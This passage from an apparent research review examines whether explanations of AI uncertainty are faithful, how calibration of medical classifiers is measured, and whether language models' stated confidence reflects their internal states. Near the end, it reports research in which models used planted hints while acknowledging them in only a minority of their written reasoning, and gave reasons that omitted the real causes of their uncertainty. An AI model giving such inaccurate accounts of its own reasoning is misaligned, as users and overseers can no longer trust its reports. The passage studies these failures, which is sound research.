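Plain prompting scored below zero in all six settings, so the explanations were slightly less likely to mention words that had a large effect. This is good evidence against simply asking these models why they are unsure, though it may not hold for other models. In additional experiments on HealthVer, plain prompting scored 0.08 and the best guided explanations scored 0.13 when Qwen had three pieces of evidence instead of two. With a model trained to reason step by step, the scores were 0.12 and 0.18.

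A correlation of 0.10 is small, because whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for about 1% of the variation in the words' effects. Sun and colleagues offer a more favourable reading, in which each 0.01 adds about one percentage point to the chance that an explanation mentions an influential word. That works if about half of the words are influential and explanations mention about half of all words. A correlation of 0.10 then corresponds to mentioning 55% of the influential words and 45% of the others. If explanations instead mention only a tenth of the words, the figures become 13% and 7%.

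With 7,200 insertions, any correlation above about 0.03 is significant at the 1% level, so a significant result can still be a small effect. That calculation treats the insertions as independent, although each group of 12 shares the same claim and evidence. In the worst case, where each group is no more informative than a single insertion, the best result of 0.102 would just miss the 1% level, and Qwen's 0.033 on HealthVer would be indistinguishable from zero.

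The results therefore support the claim that, over thousands of cases, guided explanations follow the model's uncertainty better than unguided ones, but they don't justify trusting any single explanation. A fact-checker who reads that the model is unsure because two trials disagree should treat this as a suggestion about where to look, and read about both trials herself.

A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either. Fact-checking CLUE is supposed to report conflicts between sources, but the test checks whether it mentions a random adverb. An explanation that correctly attributed the model's uncertainty to the conflict between the two trials but ignored the adverb would get no credit. An explanation could also pass the test by mentioning an influential word, even if it said the word made the model more certain when the word had the opposite effect.

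Sun and colleagues also checked the content of the explanations more directly. Qwen's steered explanations on HealthVer included 44% of the supplied pairs of passages, and 53% of the pairs they included had not been supplied. The researchers also inspected 150 pairs by hand and found that the labelling model had made 21 mistakes, 13 of which appeared in the explanations. Such an error could make a fact-checker think that two agreeing sources conflict.

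Participants ranked the explanations generated without steering slightly higher for overall quality, although these scored lower on faithfulness. Choosing explanations by these rankings would therefore have favored the less faithful version.

### What a sound evaluation would combine

An explanation of uncertainty can fail because the uncertainty estimate is wrong, because the explanation misrepresents the model, or because nobody can use it. No single test detects all three failures, and few studies have tried to test for all of them.

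| Study | Checks the uncertainty estimate | Checks the reasons | Plants a known cause | Gives people a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiller and colleagues | Only while tuning the networks | Yes | Partly, by altering inputs | No |
| Iversen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly, by inserting words | No, participants only ranked explanations |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, against the model's errors | Yes, by retraining | No | Yes, with five medical experts |

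Wang and colleagues come close to a full evaluation, but they check the estimate by showing that higher uncertainty tends to go with larger errors, which is weaker than testing calibration. Even if an estimate passes this check, a doctor may not be able to tell from it how often the model is wrong, since an uncertainty of 0.916 is not a probability.

A clinic evaluating explanations of its skin-lesion classifier's uncertainty could start by checking whether the confidence scores are calibrated, because even a faithful explanation of a misleading score is of little use to the dermatologist. It would compare the scores with biopsy results, and if the explanations often cite blur, it would do so separately for blurred and clear photographs.

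When an explanation attributes the classifier's uncertainty to blur, a nurse at the clinic can test its faithfulness by taking a sharper photograph of the same mole. This removes the blur without introducing an artificial replacement, which the benchmarks can't do. The explanation was probably right if the uncertainty falls more than it does after a new photograph of a mole for which the explanation was something other than blur.

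Planting a cause of uncertainty in the training data would let the developers test explanations of uncertainty that a new photograph can't remove. They could add a small, harmless symbol to some training images and randomly change the labels of half of those images. After training, they would confirm that the classifier was less certain about images with the symbol, then check whether the explanations pointed to the symbol.

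In the last test, dermatologists would make a decision, such as whether to retake the photograph, order a biopsy or accept the result. One group would see only the confidence score, a second would also see the explanation, and a third would see an explanation for a different mole. If the third group did as well as the second, any benefit from the explanations could not have come from their content.

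## Whether calibrated confidence is needed whatever the internal mechanism

A clinic that can't tell whether its classifier's explanations are faithful can still check the confidence scores against biopsy results. This is one argument for having every AI system report calibrated confidence, whether it is a neural network or a model simple enough to read. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, points out that explanations of a medical AI system's predictions don't capture how reliable those predictions are. If so, even a perfectly faithful explanation could leave a doctor unable to judge when to rely on the system.

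### A readable model with a misleading number

Suppose a decision tree classifies moles by whether they are wider than 6 millimetres, have a ragged border and have bled. Three moles in the training data had all of these features, and all three were malignant. A new mole with the same features reaches the same leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, and the tree outputs "malignant, 100%".

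The dermatologist can follow every step, and no post-hoc method could give her a more faithful account. But three cases can't justify certainty. If only half of all such moles were malignant, all three would still be malignant one time in eight. In a tree with 80 leaves like this, about ten would show 100% by luck. Training makes the problem worse, because the algorithm selects the questions that best separate malignant from benign moles in the training data.

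Simple smoothing adds one imaginary malignant mole and one imaginary benign mole to each leaf before computing the share that are malignant. A leaf with 3 malignant moles out of 3 then gets (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 80% instead of 100%, and a leaf with 30 out of 30 gets 31 ÷ 32, or about 97%. Smoothing doesn't change the tree's questions, so the path that explains the label stays the same. The 80% is still only a better guess, and checking it requires counting how many new moles in such leaves turn out to be malignant.

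A defender of readable models could point out that when a tree displays its counts, anyone who sees "3 of 3" will doubt the 100%. But the count doesn't show the dermatologist how far to lower the figure, which matters because she might operate at once if the true figure were 80% and order another test if it were 55%.

### A test that ignores the mechanism

Calibration matters to users because they have to decide when to act. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that if a decision depends only on a classifier's calibrated confidence, the best policy is to act whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each possible error is. In the earlier example, where missing a cancer was 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%.

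Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that passes a case to a doctor whenever it estimates a probability of error above 5%. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it would have got right, while an overconfident one lets unreliable answers through. Suppose the system estimates a 4% chance of error for each of 1,000 patients, but the true rate is 12%. The doctor sees none of these patients, and 120 of them get a wrong answer instead of the expected 40.

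This argument does not depend on how the system works. Anyone with a list of confidence scores and outcomes can test the calibration of a rule list, a neural network or a person in the same way.

People are a useful comparison because they explain their own reasoning so poorly. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on whether people meet the four principles that NIST proposes for AI. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People, including experts, also tend to misjudge their own ability.

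People's confidence in a particular decision predicts their accuracy better than chance. They often know when they have made a mistake, even without feedback. An eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if little time has passed and interrogation has not contaminated the memory. In a study of face perception, participants couldn't reliably predict their scores, but their estimates varied with the difficulty of the task.

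Human confidence can therefore be informative without being calibrated. Suppose a dermatologist is right 60% of the time when she is 80% sure and 75% of the time when she is 95% sure. Her confidence is too high, but a colleague who knew her record could correct it without knowing how she reaches her diagnoses.

The test requires a lot of data. With 100 outcomes at a reported confidence of 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Reducing it to two points takes about 2,000 outcomes. The cases must also be new to the system. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical and technical literature by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains that reusing the data developers used to choose a model tends to overestimate its accuracy.

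### Reliability before explanation

Several philosophers similarly put accuracy ahead of interpretability in medicine. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, describe the argument of Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. It is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy.

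Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why doctors can be justified in believing the output of a system they can't inspect. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that the output deserves belief if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and experimental data;
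- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because if a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe the second. This is a serious objection to post-hoc explanations, whose faithfulness is hard to test, but it has less force against a decision tree, which needs no second program. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate.

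Computational reliabilism doesn't by itself require calibration. A classifier that is right 90% of the time might count as reliable even if it reported 99% confidence in every answer. A doctor would have good reason to believe its answers in general, but couldn't use the reported confidence to tell which ones need a second look.

Critics question whether reliability is enough even for trust. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note that Durán and Jongsma themselves call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues also worry that an opaque system may hide value judgements. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient can't tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain.

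Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, because the benefit depends on how doctors respond to it. If doctors avoid a system they can't understand, a less accurate one that they do use may help patients more. Grote and colleagues argue that computational reliabilism relies on expert judgement and established standards of use, which may be unsettled in fields where AI is new. The theory may therefore assume part of what it is supposed to provide.

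Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects an increased risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups want to put the baby's safety first. A calibrated risk estimate would make the choice clearer, but doctors who accepted the same estimate could still disagree about treatment.

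### What calibration scores miss

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) treats calibration measures as a complement to accuracy measures. But one model can be less useful than another that scores equally well on both. Each of the three models in the table classifies 70% of lesions correctly.

| Model | Reported confidence | Observed accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
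|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% for every lesion | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% for half, 50% for half | 90% and 50% | 0 | 0.17 |
| C | 100% for half, 50% for half | 90% and 50% | 0.05 | 0.175 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is much more useful. If a dermatologist reviews every answer with less than 80% confidence, she has to review all 100 lesions with A but only 50 with B. Only about 5 of the 50 answers from B that she doesn't review are wrong.

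Expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, doesn't reflect this difference because it is zero for both models. It can also miss errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin covers confidence from 60% to 80%. Half of its predictions have 62% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have 78% confidence and are right 60% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the error is zero, even though the more confident predictions are less accurate.

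The Brier score does reward model B. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Model B scores 0.09 on the confident half and 0.25 on the other half, an average of 0.17.

Because the Brier score combines calibration with how well a model separates easy cases from hard ones, a good score doesn't guarantee calibration. If *c* is the stated confidence and *a* is the accuracy at that level, then

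Brier score = average of (*c* − *a*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*).

Model C's first term is 0.005 and its second is 0.17. It scores better than the calibrated model A, although one in ten of the answers it reports as certain is wrong. Bhatt and colleagues describe two common practices: using a single score such as this one, or measuring calibration and accuracy separately. Measuring them separately makes model C's false certainty easier to see.

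Both measures use only confidence and outcomes, so neither reveals anything about the mechanism. Model B might have learned which borders are ambiguous, or only which clinic takes clearer pictures.

### Which group the 70% describes

Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Classifier calibration*, describe a well-calibrated classifier as one that correctly quantifies the uncertainty of its "instance-wise predictions". But calibration is a property of groups, and every patient belongs to many of them. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 lesions a 70% probability of malignancy:

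| Lesions reported at 70% | Number | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient under 40 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Patient 40 or over | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| On the back | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Elsewhere on the body | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

For a 35-year-old with a lesion on her back, the figure is 50% by age, 80% by location and 70% overall. Philosophers call this choice of group the reference-class problem. Under Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, the dermatologist should use the narrowest group, patients under 40 with lesions on their backs. But the records might contain only six such patients, too few for a reliable estimate, as with the leaf that held three moles.

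*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning* argues that calibration is always relative to a class of tests. The classifier in the table passes a test on all lesions but fails one on patients under 40. A claim that it is "calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the groups it was tested on.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez credit it to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced it to make predictions fairer. If the classifier were multicalibrated for age and location, about 70% of the lesions it reported at 70% would be malignant in every row of the table. The guarantee covers only the groups the developers listed, so it would not cover patients under 40 with lesions on their backs unless that combination was on the list. Each additional group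 also needs enough cases of its own.

### When conditions change

A calibration test uses past cases, so its results can become outdated. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one neighbourhood, and an algorithm correctly learns to treat doubtful scans from there as serious. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps making the same diagnoses. If 80 of every 100 such patients used to have severe cancer and only 40 do now, a reported confidence of 80% is twice the true rate.

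New outcomes might not reveal the error. If surgeons remove a tumour that would never have caused harm, nobody learns that the operation was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised controlled trials can expose this kind of overtreatment.

Grote and colleagues list other reasons why a model's performance can change. As the virus that causes COVID-19 mutated, many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. A model's predictions can also change the situation it describes, for example when governments use an epidemic forecast to decide when to end a lockdown.

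Knowing how a model works can give earlier warning of failure than testing its calibration. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Its confidence could have been calibrated on photographs where wolves usually stood in snow and huskies usually didn't. Someone who knew it relied on the background could predict it would fail on huskies in snow. A calibration test would reveal the failure only after someone had collected and labelled such pictures.

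### When calibrated confidence misleads a careful user

Even in stable conditions, calibrated confidence can be hard to combine with a user's own judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which a user who follows a sensible rule can't make the best decisions. In these situations:

- the outcome and the decision each have two possible values, such as malignant or benign and treat or don't treat;
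- decisions that match the outcome are generally worth more to the user than those that don't;
- the classifier is perfectly calibrated;
- the outcome is at least as likely when the user is more confident of it.

Under the sensible rule, a user never becomes less willing to act when their own confidence or the classifier's increases. The table gives an invented example with 400 lesions.

| | Classifier reports 40% | Classifier reports 60% |
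|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist less suspicious | 10 of 100 malignant | 80 of 100 malignant |
| Dermatologist more suspicious | 70 of 100 malignant | 40 of 100 malignant |

The classifier is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 lesions it gives a 40% chance of malignancy are malignant, as are 120 of the 200 it gives a 60% chance. The dermatologist's suspicion is also informative, because 55% of the lesions are malignant when she is more suspicious, compared with 45% when she is less suspicious. But high suspicion combined with high confidence is misleading, perhaps because one harmless kind of growth both alarms her and gets a high score from the classifier.

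If every correct decision is worth one point, the best policy is to treat the two groups in which most lesions are malignant, which gives the right decision for 300 of the 400 lesions. But this policy would require the dermatologist, when she is more suspicious, to treat at 40% and not at 60%, which breaks the sensible rule. If she follows the rule, she can make at most 280 correct decisions, by treating everyone except the patients in the top left group.

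The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. In this example, the dermatologist still does better than she would by following the classifier alone, which would give 240 correct decisions. If she had seen the table, it would be rational for her to break the rule, but users rarely see such a table and would be unlikely to discover such a strange policy by themselves.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose human-aligned confidence as the remedy. Confidence is aligned if the true probability of the outcome never falls when the user's and the classifier's confidence both rise or stay the same. There is then always an optimal policy that follows the sensible rule. If alignment fails by at most a small α, some policy that follows the rule is still close to optimal. With one point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one, its expected score is at most 2.5α below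 that of the best policy.

One way to achieve alignment is to multicalibrate the classifier within each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the system would first ask the dermatologist how suspicious she was, then report 10% or 80% if she was less suspicious and 70% or 40% if she was more suspicious. She could treat every lesion above 50% and make all 300 correct decisions.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for evidence in 15,063 predictions by 471 people, who judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photograph, or a person's income. People did better with AI advice than alone on all four tasks, but they did better than the classifier alone only at identifying cities, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. This is weak evidence because there are only four tasks and they differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise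 caution for a similar reason.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 participants played a card game. They saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw the confidence of an AI that was perfectly calibrated by design, and could change their guess. When their first guess was not the better one, participants in the better-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

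That difference probably exaggerates what a developer could achieve, because the researchers varied the alignment between those groups by changing which cards participants saw, not what the AI reported. In another group, they kept the misleading cards and recalibrated the AI's figures to participants' confidence, which raised the share of optimal final guesses by only about two percentage points. Much of the misalignment remained after this change (the maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12), and the researchers expect a finer adjustment to help more.

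### Necessary for what, and sufficient for what

Whether calibration is necessary depends on what the system shows. If it displays "70%" confidence and the user weighs that figure against the consequences of a mistake, about 70% of such predictions have to be correct, whether the model is a decision tree or a neural network. A weaker requirement is often enough for a system that displays no figure.

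Alternatively, a system can withhold some answers. *Second Opinion Needed* argues that medical AI should be able to abstain by saying "I don't know". As with NIST's confidence threshold, the scores don't have to be calibrated if users never see them and the developers know how often the system's answers are wrong. The developers also have to check how often the system abstains, because a system that answered only the easiest cases would make few mistakes but be of little use. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma make a related point about doctors in *Computer Says*, where they describe epistemic humility as admitting the limits of one's knowledge and not playing down one's expertise without good reason.

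Another alternative is a prediction set, a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. A developer runs the classifier on lesions with known diagnoses and finds a cut-off that 95% of the scores for the correct diagnosis reach. For a new lesion, the system lists every diagnosis whose score reaches the cut-off, perhaps "melanoma or ordinary mole". The list will contain the right diagnosis about 95% of the time if new lesions resemble the earlier ones, even if the scores are poorly calibrated. But the 95% is again an average over a group, so the lists could contain the right diagnosis 99% of the time for common lesions and 80% of the time for rare ones.

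Sometimes users need neither a confidence score nor a substitute for one. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted a system only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate".

Calibration is not sufficient even when the number is informative and conditions are stable, because a probability doesn't show what would happen if the user acted differently. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The network's predictions for these patients could have been perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who sent them home because of their low scores would have put them in danger. To avoid that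 mistake, she would have to know why the scores were low.

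## Whether a language model's stated confidence reflects its internal state

The pneumonia network gave only a number, but a language model can also give a reason. Suppose a fact-checker gives a model two trials with different results and asks whether green tea lowers blood pressure. It replies, "Yes. I am 80% sure, because the sources conflict." This reply combines a confidence report with an explanation of uncertainty. The fact-checker could test whether answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, whether it gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked repeatedly, and whether the conflict between the trials caused its uncertainty.

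A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. The three invented models below all give the reply about green tea. The second column covers 100 claims for which each model reported 80% confidence. The next two columns show how often each model answers "yes" when the fact-checker asks about green tea ten times, first with both trials and then without the trial that found no effect.

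| Model | Correct at 80% | "Yes" with both trials | "Yes" with one trial | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Calibration |
| B | 50 of 100 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Match with its own answers |
| C | 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Stated reason |

When Model A's stated confidence is 80%, about 80% of its answers are correct, but it does not repeat the same answer about 80% of the time when asked again. Model B does repeat its answer about 80% of the time at that confidence level, but half of its answers are wrong. Model C's stated reason for its uncertainty is correct, but its stated confidence matches neither its accuracy nor how often it repeats its answer.

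In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use "faithful uncertainty" to mean that the confidence a model expresses matches how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Unlike calibration, this applies to each answer separately. "I am confident" then means that the model would probably give the same answer again, so a model that makes the same mistake every time can faithfully report 100% confidence. Yona and colleagues argue that faithful confidence is a more realistic goal than freedom from error, because the stated confidence has to match only the model's own state.

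### Comparing stated confidence with repeated answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), among others, found these probabilities well calibrated for multiple-choice and yes/no questions, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). Yona and colleagues write that later training to follow instructions tends to make models overconfident.

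Confidence stated in words or percentages has a worse record. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT models to rate their confidence in their own explanations. The ratings were often very high and were unreliable. Checking whether an explanation stayed the same when the researchers rephrased the question worked better. Stated confidence in answers has a similar problem. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

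In 2024, Yona and other colleagues proposed a way to measure faithful confidence and found that leading models fell far short. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. For each assertion in an answer, they sampled 20 more answers and computed the share that agreed with it. A second language model rated how decisive the assertion sounded, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

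faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − agreement|.

If "80% sure" counts as a decisiveness of 0.8, model A's reply about green tea scores 1 − |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.8. The score for a dataset weights each level of agreement equally, so that easy questions don't dominate.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost certain even when their answers varied widely. With the best prompt for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These scores are weaker than they look because, if every level of agreement among answers counts equally, a model that always sounded certain would score 0.5, and one that described every answer as a coin toss would score 0.75.

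Better calibration doesn't necessarily make confidence more faithful. Liu and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between calibration and faithfulness across datasets. On one set of questions, two calibration methods cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. A simpler method, which adjusts a single parameter, improved faithfulness in some cases but not others.

These scores depend on how decisive a phrase sounds to people. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, and a user could then learn to interpret it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's agreement with itself across the sentences that contained the phrase. They then checked how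 well this average predicted the model's agreement with itself in new sentences.

For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. A user who had learned how to interpret "probably" in GPT-5's answers to history questions could therefore be badly misled on mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its phrases all corresponded to about the same level of agreement and so told the user very little.

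Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order across datasets. Much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. So whether a model hedges carries some information, and much more than its choice of hedge does.

### Where the number comes from

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its stated confidence matches its behaviour, but not how it arrives at that confidence. It might compute a number only when asked, or it might routinely assess each answer and report the result on request.

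Kumaran and colleagues tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal computations researchers can inspect. They gave it a trivia question, its own answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model's activations (the numbers it computes at each token) can depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request. If those activations already determine the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before any request to do so.

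Three of the experiments intervened on these activations:

- **Steering.** The researchers added the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases to the activations at the line break. This raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The same change one token later had no effect.
- **Swapping.** They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question. The stated confidence moved towards the level for that other question, although the text in front of the model stayed the same.
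- **Blocking.** They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer at the moment of rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from looking back at the line break changed about 21%.

The blocking result appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer one, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information had also reached the words in between. Even in the short prompt, blocking left most ratings intact, so the line break is probably not the only route. Kumaran and colleagues also found the main pattern in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and much of it in a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering.

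Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the stored signal represents the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions just before the answer, at the position that produces its first token, did not affect stated confidence. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the finished answer fits the question, separately from the process that generated it.

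The model's stated confidence was no better than its token probabilities at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. A random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one about 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the average probability of the answer's tokens.

### Signals behind "I don't know"

There is more reason to think a confidence signal reflects a model's internal state if it affects whether the model answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline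 much better than their difficulty did.

The researchers also steered Gemma's activations. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This result is less conclusive because the steering signal may partly have pushed the model directly towards or away from declining. The researchers built that signal from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to decline.

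The stated rating and the confidence computed from token probabilities had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each helped predict refusals even when the other was known. A language model therefore doesn't seem to have a single "internal confidence" that its stated rating matches or misrepresents. A rating could accurately reflect the model's evaluation of an answer and still disagree with the token probabilities that produced the answer.

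Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a sharper separation in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of activations. One probe estimated how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the true rate in one of the models. Another probe estimated the confidence the model stated when asked only how sure it was.

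The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar infer that the models encode good information about their accuracy but do not use it in their confidence reports. Using the accuracy signal to steer the stated confidence improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

The perpendicular weights that Miao and Ungar found are the best evidence against the idea that stated confidence reflects the model's internal information about its own reliability. But perpendicular weights don't by themselves show that two signals are unrelated. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only one of them is perpendicular to a probe that uses only the other, yet both give the same result. Miao and Ungar also took most of their measurements before the model answered, whereas Kumaran and colleagues located the evaluation just after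 the answer. Miao and Ungar do report that steering worked similarly with activations from the end of the answer.

The two studies could both be right if a model assesses its answer but poorly translates that assessment into a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that inflate the number. They mainly studied two 3-billion-parameter models, focusing on wrong answers that the models had rated highly. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one without changing the rest of the text, the model's confidence sometimes fell sharply. They used these cases to trace the inflation to a small group of components in the middle and later layers.

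Suppressing the ten most important components in a Llama model reduced its expected calibration error on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.018, which shows that a small group of components can push a model's stated confidence far too high. The corrected reports may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model's Brier score afterwards was 0.161, almost the same as the 0.16 of a model that is right 20% of the time and reports 20% confidence for every answer.

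### Tests of introspection

Whether a model's stated confidence counts as a self-report depends on what counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a modest standard, under which the report must accurately describe an internal state that helped cause it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also requires that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output, and that it internally represent being in that state before reporting it.

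Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models by injecting the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was injected at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and the tests did not directly demonstrate the internal representation.

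Critics suggested that models might only detect that something is abnormal, or that injecting a concept makes them more likely to say "yes" to anything. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which a bias towards "yes" can't explain success. They injected a concept at one of ten places in the text and asked the model which place it was, or whether there was no change. Three open models chose the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Different attention heads affected whether the model reported a change and where it located the change. Zou and colleagues regard detecting an abnormality as a form of introspection if it meets Lindsey's conditions, so their test does not try to rule out that explanation.

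These experiments show that a model's words can depend on internal changes that leave no trace in the text. But the experiments don't concern confidence, and the changes are artificial ones that would never occur in normal use.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which a model introspects only if it reports its own state better than another model could from the same text. The paper applies this standard to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Earlier work had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that these reports followed the style of the sentence rather than the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

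Results on other abilities are mixed. Zou and colleagues cite a study which found that models can predict their own behaviour better than another model with the same training data can. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Stated confidence meets part of the modest standard, since swapping the activations changed the rating while the text stayed fixed. It is more doubtful that it meets the higher standard, because another model with the same knowledge could also evaluate how well an answer fits a question. To test for privileged access, researchers could show a second model the question and answer and ask it to predict how often the first would repeat the answer. If the second model predicted this as well as the first model's own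 rating did, the rating would be a competent review of the answer, but there would be no special reason to call it a self-report.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its internal state does not extend to the reasons it gives for that confidence. In fact-checking tests by Sun and colleagues, the reasons models gave in response to plain prompts were slightly less likely to mention the words that most affected the models' uncertainty. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites related results about the reasons models give for their answers. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

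Lindsey's results show that a report can be partly right. In one example, Claude detected an injected pattern for capital letters and described it as "overly intense". The detection depended on the pattern, but nothing confirmed that the description did, and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments. Similarly, if a model says "I am 80% sure, because the sources conflict", the number could depend on an internal signal while the reason only sounds plausible.

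Yona and colleagues treat the problem as unsolved and want research on tracing uncertainty to its source. A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. The first case calls for a reply such as "It depends on what you meant", and the second for one such as "I don't recall".

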